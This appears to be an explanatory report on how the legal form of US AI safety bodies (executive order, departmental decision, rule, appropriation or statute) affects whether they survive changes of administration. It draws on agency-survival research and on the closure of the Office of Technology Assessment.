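# Statutes versus executive action as foundations for lasting AI safety institutions

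## How US government bodies and rules are created and undone

Governments have used several legal forms to set up AI safety institutions, which include offices that test advanced AI models, boards that advise officials, and rules on what AI developers must report. In the United States, a president can create one by executive order, a written directive to federal agencies. A cabinet secretary can create one by internal decision, an agency can write a binding rule, and Congress can pass a statute, which only another law or a court ruling can remove. Forms that are faster to create are usually easier for the next administration to undo, so the choice of form affects whether a safety body outlasts the administration that created it.

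Events at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in early 2025 show the difference. On 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting secretary dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees in a single memo, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The memo emptied the committees without abolishing them. Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) and attached a list of 35 committees with the legal basis of each. Congress had created 20 of them by statute. Four rested on presidential orders, and nearly all the rest on the secretary's own authority. In March, the department abolished eight committees, listed in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). These included the Artificial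 Intelligence Safety and Security Board and the Secret Service's Cyber Investigations Advisory Board, but none of the 20 statutory committees. Congress had used a defense act to create a committee that advises the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. That committee lost its members like the others, but only Congress could abolish it.

American AI policy uses six legal forms, here in rough order of how easily a later government can reverse them.

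| Form | Who makes it | Usual time | How a later government undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | President | Days to months | A new order, effective at once |
| Departmental decision | Secretary or agency head | Days to months | A new decision |
| Agency rule | Agency, under a statute | One to four years | A new rulemaking, by the same steps |
| Appropriation | Congress | Yearly | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
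| Authorization | Congress | Months, if it joins a yearly bill | Another statute, an expiry date, or no money |
| Standalone statute | Congress | Often years | Another statute or a court ruling |

### Executive orders and memoranda

An executive order needs no vote and no public notice. Under a procedure that President Kennedy set out in 1962, the White House budget office circulates a draft among the agencies, Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal, and the president signs it. In *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, Richards (2021) says three drafts and three rounds of comment are common, but that presidents have issued significant orders without following the procedure. The real limits are on what an order can do. It must rest on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Roger Porter, who worked in the White House under three presidents, noted in a Harvard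 Kennedy School interview that a president can neither create nor abolish a department by order, nor spend money that Congress has not appropriated. A new body created by order therefore has to use staff and funds that some agency already has.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president revokes it. Revoking it takes only a new order and no one else's consent. Richards traces one requirement, that federal contractors post a notice telling workers they need not join a union, through four presidents. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush restored it and Barack Obama revoked it again, the last three each within a month of taking office. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda in one document. A presidential memorandum works much like an order.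 The main practical difference is that the president need not always publish it.

Congress can cancel an order that rests on delegated power, but a president who likes the order can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress can also deny funding. In spending acts from 1997 to 2009, it repeatedly barred funds for a legal office that Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943. Congress can also protect an order by writing its terms into statute (codifying it). It did this with a set of sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to lift them now has to follow the steps in the statute.

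### Decisions by a department

Many offices inside federal departments have no statute of their own. A secretary creates them using the power to delegate work to subordinates and a general "housekeeping" law that lets department heads organize their department's business. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) gives examples, including a board that a labor secretary created to decide whistleblower appeals and that a federal appeals court upheld. Creating, moving or closing such an office requires no public comment. DHS moved the federal air marshals from one of its agencies to another in 2003 and moved them back in 2005. Congress can limit this freedom by naming an office in a statute or by appropriating money to that office for a particular task, since the executive branch generally cannot then give that money to anyone else.

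Advisory committees have an extra weakness because, under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), they end automatically after two years unless their statute provides otherwise or the president or agency head renews them. To renew a discretionary committee, an agency head must find in writing that it is essential to the agency's business, so a new secretary can end one by letting it expire. An agency head cannot close a committee that a president has ordered as long as the order stands. The Department of Homeland Security created the AI Safety and Security Board under Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on the first day of his second term. By March the department was listing the board among its discretionary committees.

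### Agency rules

An agency can write binding rules only where a statute gives it the power. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the steps set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later if it has large economic effects.

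Estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend on which rules are counted. The GAO found an average of about four years across 16 rules it studied in 2009, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Public Citizen (2016), an advocacy group, put the average at 3.4 years for economically significant rules finished in 2015. A study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave a median of 13 months, but its sample included some rules that agencies issued without a waiting period. All three figures are at least about a decade old.

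To repeal a finished rule, an agency must repeat the slow process used to issue it, and anyone harmed by the repeal can sue if the agency skips steps. But a new president can halt an unfinished rule on the first day in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* explains. An administration that begins a rule in the second half of its term may therefore leave no rule in place. Congress can also cancel a recent rule quickly under the Congressional Review Act.

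Finished rules have also become less protected. The 1946 act lets an agency skip prior comment for "good cause", when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have treated this as an emergency measure. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes much wider use since 2025 and cites a count in which agencies issued about 31% of final rules without notice and comment in the administration's first six months. The GAO found that in ordinary years between 2013 and January 2025 agencies issued two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. The two counts cover different sets of rules, so they cannot establish the size of the increase. One of the newer cases shows how agencies can use the exception. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed deadlines for oil and gas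 companies to cut methane emissions, with immediate effect, and environmental groups sued. The agency took comments afterwards and issued a final version in December. The court then dismissed the challenge to the first version as moot, so the companies got their delay without any judge ruling on whether skipping prior comment was legal.

A rule is even weaker if it rests on an executive order. In February 2025, the White House's environmental council withdrew its regulations without first taking public comment. One of its reasons was that the president had revoked the order under which it had issued them. Courts still enforce the comment requirement. In 2026, a federal judge struck down much of a rule on immigration appeals because the Justice Department had skipped public comment, and the government appealed. Hart-Curran and Kranz also found that few agencies had acted on White House instructions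 to repeal, without comment, any regulation they considered unlawful.

### Appropriations and authorizations

Congress creates a body and funds it through separate acts. An authorization is a statute that creates a program or body, or permits spending on it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. The Constitution forbids agencies to spend Treasury money without an appropriation. Different committees write the two kinds of law. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Senate Commerce Committee can write an authorization for a large sum, and the Appropriations Committee can then provide a tenth of it or nothing, because the authorized amount is not binding.

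Congress can create a body without funding it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for highly capable AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, so its members must find both within the department. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee had met, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce a meeting. The committee's authorization expires at the end of 2027.

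Congress also often funds programs whose authorizations have expired, and an office that a secretary set up can run for years on a department's general funds. Such an office depends on each year's spending decision and can end without a repeal, because appropriations lapse on their own. When Congress is late with its spending bills, it usually extends the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months, normally with a bar on new activities, so a newly authorized body has to wait.

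An agency's funding is harder to take away once Congress has appropriated it for the year. In 1973 President Nixon requested no further funds for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency, and its head immediately began to shut it down. A federal court stopped the shutdown because Congress had already funded the agency through the end of June and had required its programs to run until 1975. In 1974 Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act, which restricts a president's power to withhold appropriated money. Trump's budget director has called that act unconstitutional, and by June 2025 the Government Accountability Office had almost 40 investigations open into possible violations.

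### Statutes and the 60-vote threshold

A bill becomes law when both houses pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. The Senate can pass a bill by a majority, but senators can keep debate open, and closing debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. After the 2024 election the Republicans held 53 seats, so an ordinary bill needed at least seven senators from outside the party. Closing debate also takes days of the Senate's time, which its leaders ration. A minor bill can pass without debate, but only if no senator objects. A technology bill that most senators mildly favor may therefore never reach a vote. In the first 100 days of his second term, Trump signed more than 140 executive orders and five bills.

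The Senate's 60-vote threshold also protects existing statutes, because repealing one generally takes 60 votes too. However, the Senate can change taxes and spending by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Tax credits and grant programs can therefore be repealed this way, while purely regulatory laws cannot. Statutes may also contain expiry dates. A president cannot repeal a law but still chooses the officials who carry it out and sets their enforcement priorities.

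### The defense authorization act as a vehicle

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades. The act sets military policy and authorizes defense programs, and few members want to be seen blocking it. The armed services committee in each house drafts a version, leaders negotiate a common text, and members vote on the whole bill, so a provision that could never get floor time alone can pass as one of hundreds. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, including a ban on government use of certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

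Passing AI provisions through the annual defense authorization act has drawbacks. Congressional leaders can drop a clause in the last days of negotiation, as they did with a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before the 2026 act passed. Most of the act's AI provisions bind the Pentagon and its suppliers, not AI developers in general. The act also authorizes programs without funding them, so whatever it creates still needs an appropriation.

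Congress can, however, tighten its oversight of an executive policy through successive acts. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a departmental decision that the Pentagon can rewrite. In the act for 2024, Congress required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next act required annual reports, and the 2026 act required written notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's review process. These requirements don't prevent changes, and in June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Senate's draft for 2027, as it stood in July, would have gone further by putting minimum requirements for the policy into statute.

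### Voluntary standards

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or managing a risk. Standards bodies are organizations, usually private, in which engineers and other experts from companies, universities and governments write these documents by consensus. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva and a sister body published a standard for managing AI systems. NIST, a government agency, takes part in writing standards and publishes its own guidance, but it cannot regulate.

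A voluntary standard becomes binding only when a contract, an agency rule or a statute requires it. For example, the 2026 defense act directed the Pentagon to draw on NIST's security guidance in a framework for AI systems, and to apply that framework to contractors through its purchasing rules. A 1995 law also directs federal agencies to use privately developed standards where practical instead of writing their own.

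A privately written standard can survive a change of administration. A new administration can stop citing it or withdraw federal experts from the committee that writes it, but cannot repeal it because the government did not issue it. Companies that have built the standard into their contracts, audits and products also have reason to keep it, whoever holds office. NIST guidance is less protected because a new administration can order the agency to rewrite or withdraw it. The old text then stays in force only in the contracts and company policies that adopted it.

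## What political science finds about which policies and agencies last

The legal form of a body or rule determines what a later government has to do to remove it, but not whether that government will try. Presidents have left most of their predecessors' executive orders in force, and Congress has closed many agencies it had created by statute. Some political scientists explain this by studying how a policy changes the politics around it after it takes effect. Others count the agencies and orders that have ended and compare them with those that remain.

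### Policy feedback

Scholars had long studied what causes policies. Pierson (1992) argued that policies also have political effects, because they change the conditions in which later governments decide whether to keep them. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Pierson compared two attempts to cut state pensions in the 1980s. When Ronald Reagan proposed cuts to Social Security in 1981, the program had been paying monthly pensions for four decades, and the Senate voted 96–0 for a resolution against the plan. Margaret Thatcher's government succeeded in cutting Britain's earnings-related state pension in 1986. That scheme had started only in 1978, so few retired people depended on it yet.

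*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes two main ways that policy feedback works. First, policies give people resources and incentives. A pension program gives retired people an income to protect and a reason to organize, and gives the officials who run it a budget and expertise. Second, policies give people information and cues about how to see an issue. Workers who see a pension contribution on every payslip, for example, tend to regard the pension as something they have earned. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) adds that the longer a country follows one course, the harder it becomes to switch, because people have made plans and built organizations around the existing arrangement.

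Executive action can also produce feedback, and quickly. In 1960 two Democrats in Congress proposed studying a program to send volunteers to poor countries, and Republicans rejected the idea. President Kennedy then created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961. By the time Congress took up a statute for it, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers at work in eight countries, according to Howell and Lewis (2002) in *Agencies by Presidential Design*. They argue that Congress could do little by then except keep paying for it or fight the groups that had grown up around it.

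Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order in 1941 to fight racial discrimination in the defense industries. It could investigate complaints but not enforce anything, and a bill to establish it by statute and strengthen its powers died in committee. The next four presidents each built on it with new bodies, so the government's role in fighting job discrimination continued after the commission ended.

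Feedback can also work against a policy. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, writes that programs can build large constituencies and change what interest groups and officials want, but that some provoke organized opposition instead. A policy may impose losses that well-organized groups did not foresee when it passed. Politicians may campaign on those losses, since voters tend to react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. As a policy's faults become clear, people may also propose alternatives that nobody first considered. Daugbjerg and Bazzan, in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, use this kind of feedback to explain why a government abandoned one of its environmental regulation instruments.

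A policy can create both defenders and opponents. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a president who opens coastal waters to oil drilling by order. Oil companies that have invested in rigs will resist a reversal, while owners of beach houses may organize to demand one. Which side is stronger depends on who gains, who loses and how well each is organized. An office that tests a technology or writes advice pays no pensions and awards few contracts, so by this reasoning it has few natural defenders, whatever its legal form.

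### Change without repeal

A government that lacks the votes to repeal a law can still change what the law does. Since 2005 the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, the political scientists Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney, and others have developed terms for four kinds of gradual change.

Layering means adding new rules or bodies without removing the old ones. In 1974 Congress created individual retirement accounts, which give workers a tax advantage for saving privately. Social Security stayed in place, but private savings became a larger part of the retirement system.

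Policy drift happens when a policy's effects change because its text isn't updated as circumstances change. The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009, but Congress did not link it to inflation. Fifteen years later it was still $7.25, which bought nearly a third less. Opponents of a higher wage only had to block new bills for its value to keep falling.

Conversion means redirecting an existing body or rule to new purposes. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to break up business monopolies, and federal courts soon applied it to strikes and boycotts by labor unions.

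Displacement means replacing an existing body or rule with another. In 1973 the federal government abolished four narcotics agencies and created the Drug Enforcement Administration to do their work.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the likelihood of each kind of institutional change depends on whether opponents are strong enough to block formal change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

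| | Rules leave little room | Rules leave much room |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can block formal change | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents cannot block formal change | Displacement | Conversion |

The minimum wage fits this scheme badly. Its text leaves employers and officials no discretion, and it drifted because nobody could adjust the number without a new law. Later work by Thelen with Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson puts more weight on this rigidity, arguing that precise rules drift when legislators cannot update them and vague rules invite conversion. A statute about a fast-changing technology risks both, because a fixed number in the text goes out of date and a broad mandate lets each new administration decide its purpose. Hardly anyone can block changes to an office that rests only on an executive order or a secretary's decision, so a new administration can convert or displace it at will.

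### How long agencies survive

For decades scholars described government agencies as nearly immortal. The best evidence came from Herbert Kaufman, who in 1976 examined 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. His sample left out every agency both created and closed between those two years, so it favored durable ones.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) instead tracked agencies from their creation. It used the *United States Government Manual* to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) gives a slightly revised count of 250 of 423, also 59%. The median agency lasted ten years.

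To find out which agencies were most at risk, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study patient survival. The model estimates a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t. Each x is a feature of the agency or of the political situation that year, such as whether a statute created the agency, and each b is the estimated weight of that feature. A feature therefore multiplies the risk by a constant factor. The method can also use agencies that were still running in 1997, even though their full lifespans were unknown.

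The weight for statutory agencies was −0.73, and exp(−0.73) is 0.48, so their yearly risk of termination was about half that of agencies begun by executive action, holding the other features equal. The risk rose by about 67% if the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when control was split. By Lewis's calculation, a switch from one party controlling both branches to the other controlling both raised the risk 236% above its normal level. A new House majority had little clear effect unless it came as part of such a switch.

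An agency's age matters too. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied 395 of the same agencies, of which 227 had ended. The risk of ending was fairly low in the first year, highest between the second and fifth years, and then declined unevenly. This differs from the economist Anthony Downs's 1967 argument that agencies face the most danger when they are new and grow safer as they win supporters. Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a visible failure, and wait for this evidence because closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse. This would also explain why agencies were less likely to end in years of large budget deficits, since a closure usually costs money at first.

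The timing is awkward for any agency that a president creates, because one that starts in the first year of a presidency reaches its fifth year just as the next term begins, possibly under an opponent. Carpenter and Lewis also separated the kinds of executive action that the earlier study had grouped together. Using a Cox model, they estimated that agencies created by statute had about a third of the yearly risk of termination of those created by executive order, while agencies created by departmental order had about two-thirds.

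Congress can protect an agency further through its design. Lewis studied five features that limit a president's influence: a statutory origin, exemption from presidential reorganization, exemption from the White House budget office's normal review, fixed terms for the agency's leaders, and rules that reserve some seats for another party. Agencies with any of these lasted longer. A statutory origin raised the chance of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Agencies exempt from normal budget review had about a 60% chance of lasting that long, against 20% for others. Fixed terms made a smaller difference, 35% against 25%. Once Lewis accounted for the other features, agencies under a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to survive 50 years.

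Lewis explains the advantage by noting that the political center of Congress moves more slowly than the White House does. An agency outside the president's reach tends to keep making decisions that a majority in Congress can accept, so Congress has less reason to close it. Lewis considers this point necessary to the explanation because elections that bring in a hostile president can also bring in a Congress able to change the law.

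### How long executive orders survive

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) applied survival analysis to executive orders, covering revocations between 1937 and 2013. The results supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on the circumstances in which a president signs it and partly on the later political climate. Thrower told the Hoover Institution in an interview that orders lasted about five years on average before a president first amended or superseded them, and up to 13 years before a president revoked them outright. Thrower's later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, reported that orders signed during conflict between the president and Congress last longer, and attributed this to better drafting and wider agreement. Presidents who expect resistance tend to moderate what they order.

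Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's analysis in the supplement to their own study and found that several of the estimated effects grew, shrank or reversed direction depending on which control variables the model included. The most stable result was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors with whom they disagree. The researchers also found errors in the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president, but correcting them changed little. A single order, which Reagan signed in 1986 to clear away obsolete directives, accounted for about 23% of all the revocations in the original data.

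Lowande and Poznansky studied about 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked about three-quarters of them. They also asked whether an order lasts longer when its results are hard to undo. They counted an order as hard to undo if it released, moved or altered government property, or assigned property or personnel to a particular purpose. About 41% of orders qualified. Among non-ceremonial orders, presidents had revoked 21% of the hard-to-undo orders and 30% of the rest. Within the next presidential term, and controlling for political conditions, the gap was 6.6 percentage points, which is large given that presidents revoked only 11% of orders that soon.

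An executive order can have effects that outlast it. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what police forces received because the Pentagon had already scrapped most of the returned equipment. In Michigan, the National Guard destroyed the old armored vehicles in target practice.

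Orders that set up task forces or advisory boards are generally less durable, because such bodies borrow existing staff and produce recommendations. A body like the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board leaves little that a later president would find hard to undo. Hard-to-undo orders made up most executive orders until the early 1950s, but only about one in five since the 1980s.

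Executive orders have a high survival rate partly because many are routine. These orders adjust pay scales, rename buildings and delegate paperwork, and few presidents have a reason to revoke them. In the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone*, a researcher who studied about 34,000 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020, many of them not executive orders, estimated that only about 20% were significant. The average survival rate is therefore a poor guide to whether one contested order on a new technology will last.

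The historical figures may also understate the present risk. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) counted 4,244 orders from Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508 of them, or 12%. That share is lower than Lowande and Poznansky's partly because it leaves out Roosevelt's orders and counts only reversals by successors. No president in that period reversed more than eight orders in his first 30 days, whereas Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda on a single day in 2025. In 2024 Lowande and Poznansky cited the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Environmental Justice, an executive creation from the early 1990s, as having outlasted two presidents who opposed its work. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would close its environmental justice offices.

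### Selection and hollowing out

Agencies created by statute last longer than others, but the statute may not be the reason. Congress tends to legislate for bodies that are large, prominent and widely supported, and such bodies might have lasted under any legal form. Howell and Lewis's figures for agencies created between 1946 and 1995 show how much statutory agencies differed from the others at the start.

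| How the agency began | Number | Had its own line in the budget | Average first budget request, for those with a line | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 71% | $4.1 billion | 17.6 years |
| Executive order | 43 | 42% | $174 million | 8.8 years |
| Departmental order | 172 | 49% | $2.5 billion | 12.1 years |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 87% | $2.1 billion | 18.6 years |

The average lives are rough because they do not allow for agencies that were still running when the data ended. Until a Supreme Court ruling ended the method in 1983, a president could send Congress a reorganization plan that took effect unless Congress objected. Presidents designed the agencies created this way, including the Environmental Protection Agency, yet they lasted as long as agencies created by statute. This may mean that an agency lasts when Congress accepts it and it is big enough to matter,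 whether or not Congress wrote the law. But the plans also had the force of law, which could also explain why the agencies lasted.

Lewis tried to correct for selection by controlling for each agency's function, whether it had its own line in the budget, and whether one party controlled the government when it began. Agencies created by statute still lasted longer. But Lewis acknowledges that the ideal control would be the strength of an agency's support among the groups it serves, and that no measure of this existed. Policy feedback theory treats that support as a main cause of survival, so it probably explains some of the apparent effect of statutes.

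Classifying agencies by how they began creates an error in the opposite direction. Howell and Lewis list the Peace Corps under executive orders because it began with one, although Congress gave it a statute within months. Agencies like this make executive orders look more durable than they are.

Comparing similar bodies within one department avoids some of these difficulties. When the Department of Homeland Security closed committees in March 2025, it spared every statutory one. Officials were choosing among committees of the same type, at the same time and under the same leadership, so the legal form itself made a difference.

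But the survival studies measure only whether a body formally exists. They overstate how often the government abandons a task, because when Congress closed an agency it usually gave the work to another. In 1995, for example, it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and passed the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. The studies also miss cases in which the government keeps an agency but changes its purpose. Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it had merely changed its name or moved intact into a larger agency. By that rule, the US AI Safety Institute would count as a survivor after 2025, when the Commerce Department gave it a new name and new priorities but left it where it was.

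The studies also miss hollowing out, in which a government leaves a law or body formally in place but removes its money, staff, leadership or enforcement. The statutory committees at Homeland Security would count as survivors because they outlasted the closures, even though they had already lost all their members.

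## The Office of Technology Assessment and the power to withhold money

Congress can also shut down a body it created by statute just by ending its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised members of Congress on new technologies for more than two decades. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it. Members of both parties are now trying to bring it back, partly because of AI. Meanwhile, Congress is in a dispute with the president over money that Congress provided but the administration will not spend.

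### An advice office for Congress

In the 1960s Congress voted on large scientific programs with little technical advice of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created a congressional agency to give early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Some members objected that existing congressional agencies could do the work more cheaply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

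A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Its chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner. Only a committee chair, the board or the director (after consulting the board) could start a study. A committee chair could do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee, but an ordinary member could not order one.

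By 1977 the office's first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over (Federation of American Scientists, *Demand is the Hard Part*, 2026). The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing expert panels. The panels included people who disagreed with one another, and the reports set out options without recommending one. Over its life the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

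Congress raised the office's budget from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, although after inflation it peaked in 1992. The office's final staff size is less certain. Congress capped it at 143 employees, but budget documents for 1994 list 197, possibly because they include contractors.

### Closure without repeal

Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds those agencies, conceded that OTA had done a good job but said the Congressional Research Service and the GAO could do the same work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's staff and money to the Congressional Research Service. A supporter, Henry Hyde, said the compromise would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22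 million to $15 million.

The records conflict on whether the House approved this idea. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that the House had adopted an amendment transferring the office's functions, but according to the Congressional Research Service's history, Houghton's amendment did not pass. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would damage the research service, and the transfer never became law.

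The spending law of 19 November 1995 dealt with the closure in two short sections, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. They allowed the office to keep paying dismissed employees for up to 60 days while they looked for work, and put its records and property under the control of the Architect of the Capitol, who manages the Capitol's buildings. Congress provided $3.6 million for the shutdown, and funding ended in February 1996. Neither section repealed the 1972 act, and the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2023) still contains the sentence creating the office.

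Because appropriations lapse on their own, OTA's opponents could close it without repealing anything, by leaving its money out of a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. Survival statistics count this as the end of an agency, and the Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of Lewis's 2002 study, lists OTA among the agencies that had ceased to exist by 1997. OTA was entirely outside the president's reach, which Lewis linked to longer agency lives, but this did not protect it from Congress.

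### Why it had few defenders

If one of OTA's reports improved a law, the benefit was spread across the public, and few people would have known the source. Its direct clients were committee chairs, who come from the majority party. When the House majority changed in the 1994 election, OTA lost the House chairs who had been ordering its studies. The House also appointed no members to OTA's board in the new Congress, so only the senators oversaw the office during its last year.

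But its reports could make enemies. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, a priority of President Reagan's, and the office refused. That year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused some of its staff of putting their wish to discredit the missile defense program ahead of balanced analysis. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, replied years later that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

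The Federation of American Scientists, which supports reviving the office, argues that it closed because too few members used it. Its studies could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had decided. But the federation also writes that both parties had come to trust the office, which seems to conflict with the Republican complaints. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* said Republicans opposed restoring OTA mainly because they believed it was biased. Low demand and distrust probably reinforced each other, since members who suspected the office of bias had little reason to ask it for studies.

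### The GAO's replacement and attempts at revival

Because the 1972 act is still law, Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House included $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the final law left the money out. Thirty-four House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025 (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025), but the office remained closed.

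Congress built up the GAO instead. In 2001 it told the GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which became a 2002 report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team, starting with 49 people and planning for as many as 140. The GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, far fewer than OTA's 750 publications, though OTA's total includes many shorter papers.

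Congress never gave the GAO statutory authority for technology assessment and guided the work mainly through the reports that accompany spending bills. The GAO's technology team has still grown, while the Office of Technology Assessment, which has a statute, has had no staff for three decades. One likely reason is that the GAO is a large agency that members of Congress already use for audits, so its technology team does not need a separate vote each year to continue.

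The GAO's work has also weakened the case for reopening OTA. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress commissioned to study the technical advice it receives, did not evaluate a revival because it believed Congress had given OTA's task to the GAO. Its 2019 report recommended a smaller office under a congressional science and technology adviser. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, doubted that Congress would sustain a revived OTA after choosing for 25 years not to have one. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an adviser's office of this kind.

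On 29 October 2026, Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three other Democrats and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, joined as sponsors. Their announcement listed AI first among the technologies Congress needs help understanding. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes several provisions that address old complaints. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. It could also borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year.

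The bill specifies no funding, however. Its sponsors introduced it about two months before the end of the Congress, and similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses. Even if it passes, the new office will depend on the same yearly funding vote that closed the old one.

### Money that Congress provides and the president withholds

A president can produce a similar result by declining to spend money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. Canceling that money, called rescission, normally requires a new law. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to rescind money and can withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a rescission in that time, the administration has to release the money.

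In a "pocket rescission", the president sends the request so close to 30 September, when most annual appropriations expire, that the money lapses before the 45 days are over, even if Congress does nothing. The White House argues that this is legal because the 1974 act does not expressly forbid it. The GAO, which reviews these requests for Congress, says the act requires the money to be available for spending unless Congress passes a bill rescinding it.

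The Trump administration used the tactic in 2025 to cancel more than $4 billion in foreign aid. Humanitarian groups sued, and a lower court blocked the cancellation, finding that the administration's reading had "no support in the text" of the act. The Supreme Court then let the withholding go ahead. In a brief order quoted in Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the Court said the administration had made a sufficient showing that the act did not allow the groups to sue. It also said the potential harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups, and that the order was not a final ruling on the merits.

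This left open whether the tactic is legal and who can challenge it. If private groups cannot sue under the act, enforcement falls largely to the GAO, whose opinions have little practical effect unless it goes to court itself. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, points to a clause in the act that preserves the claims of any party in a lawsuit over impoundment. It also notes that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

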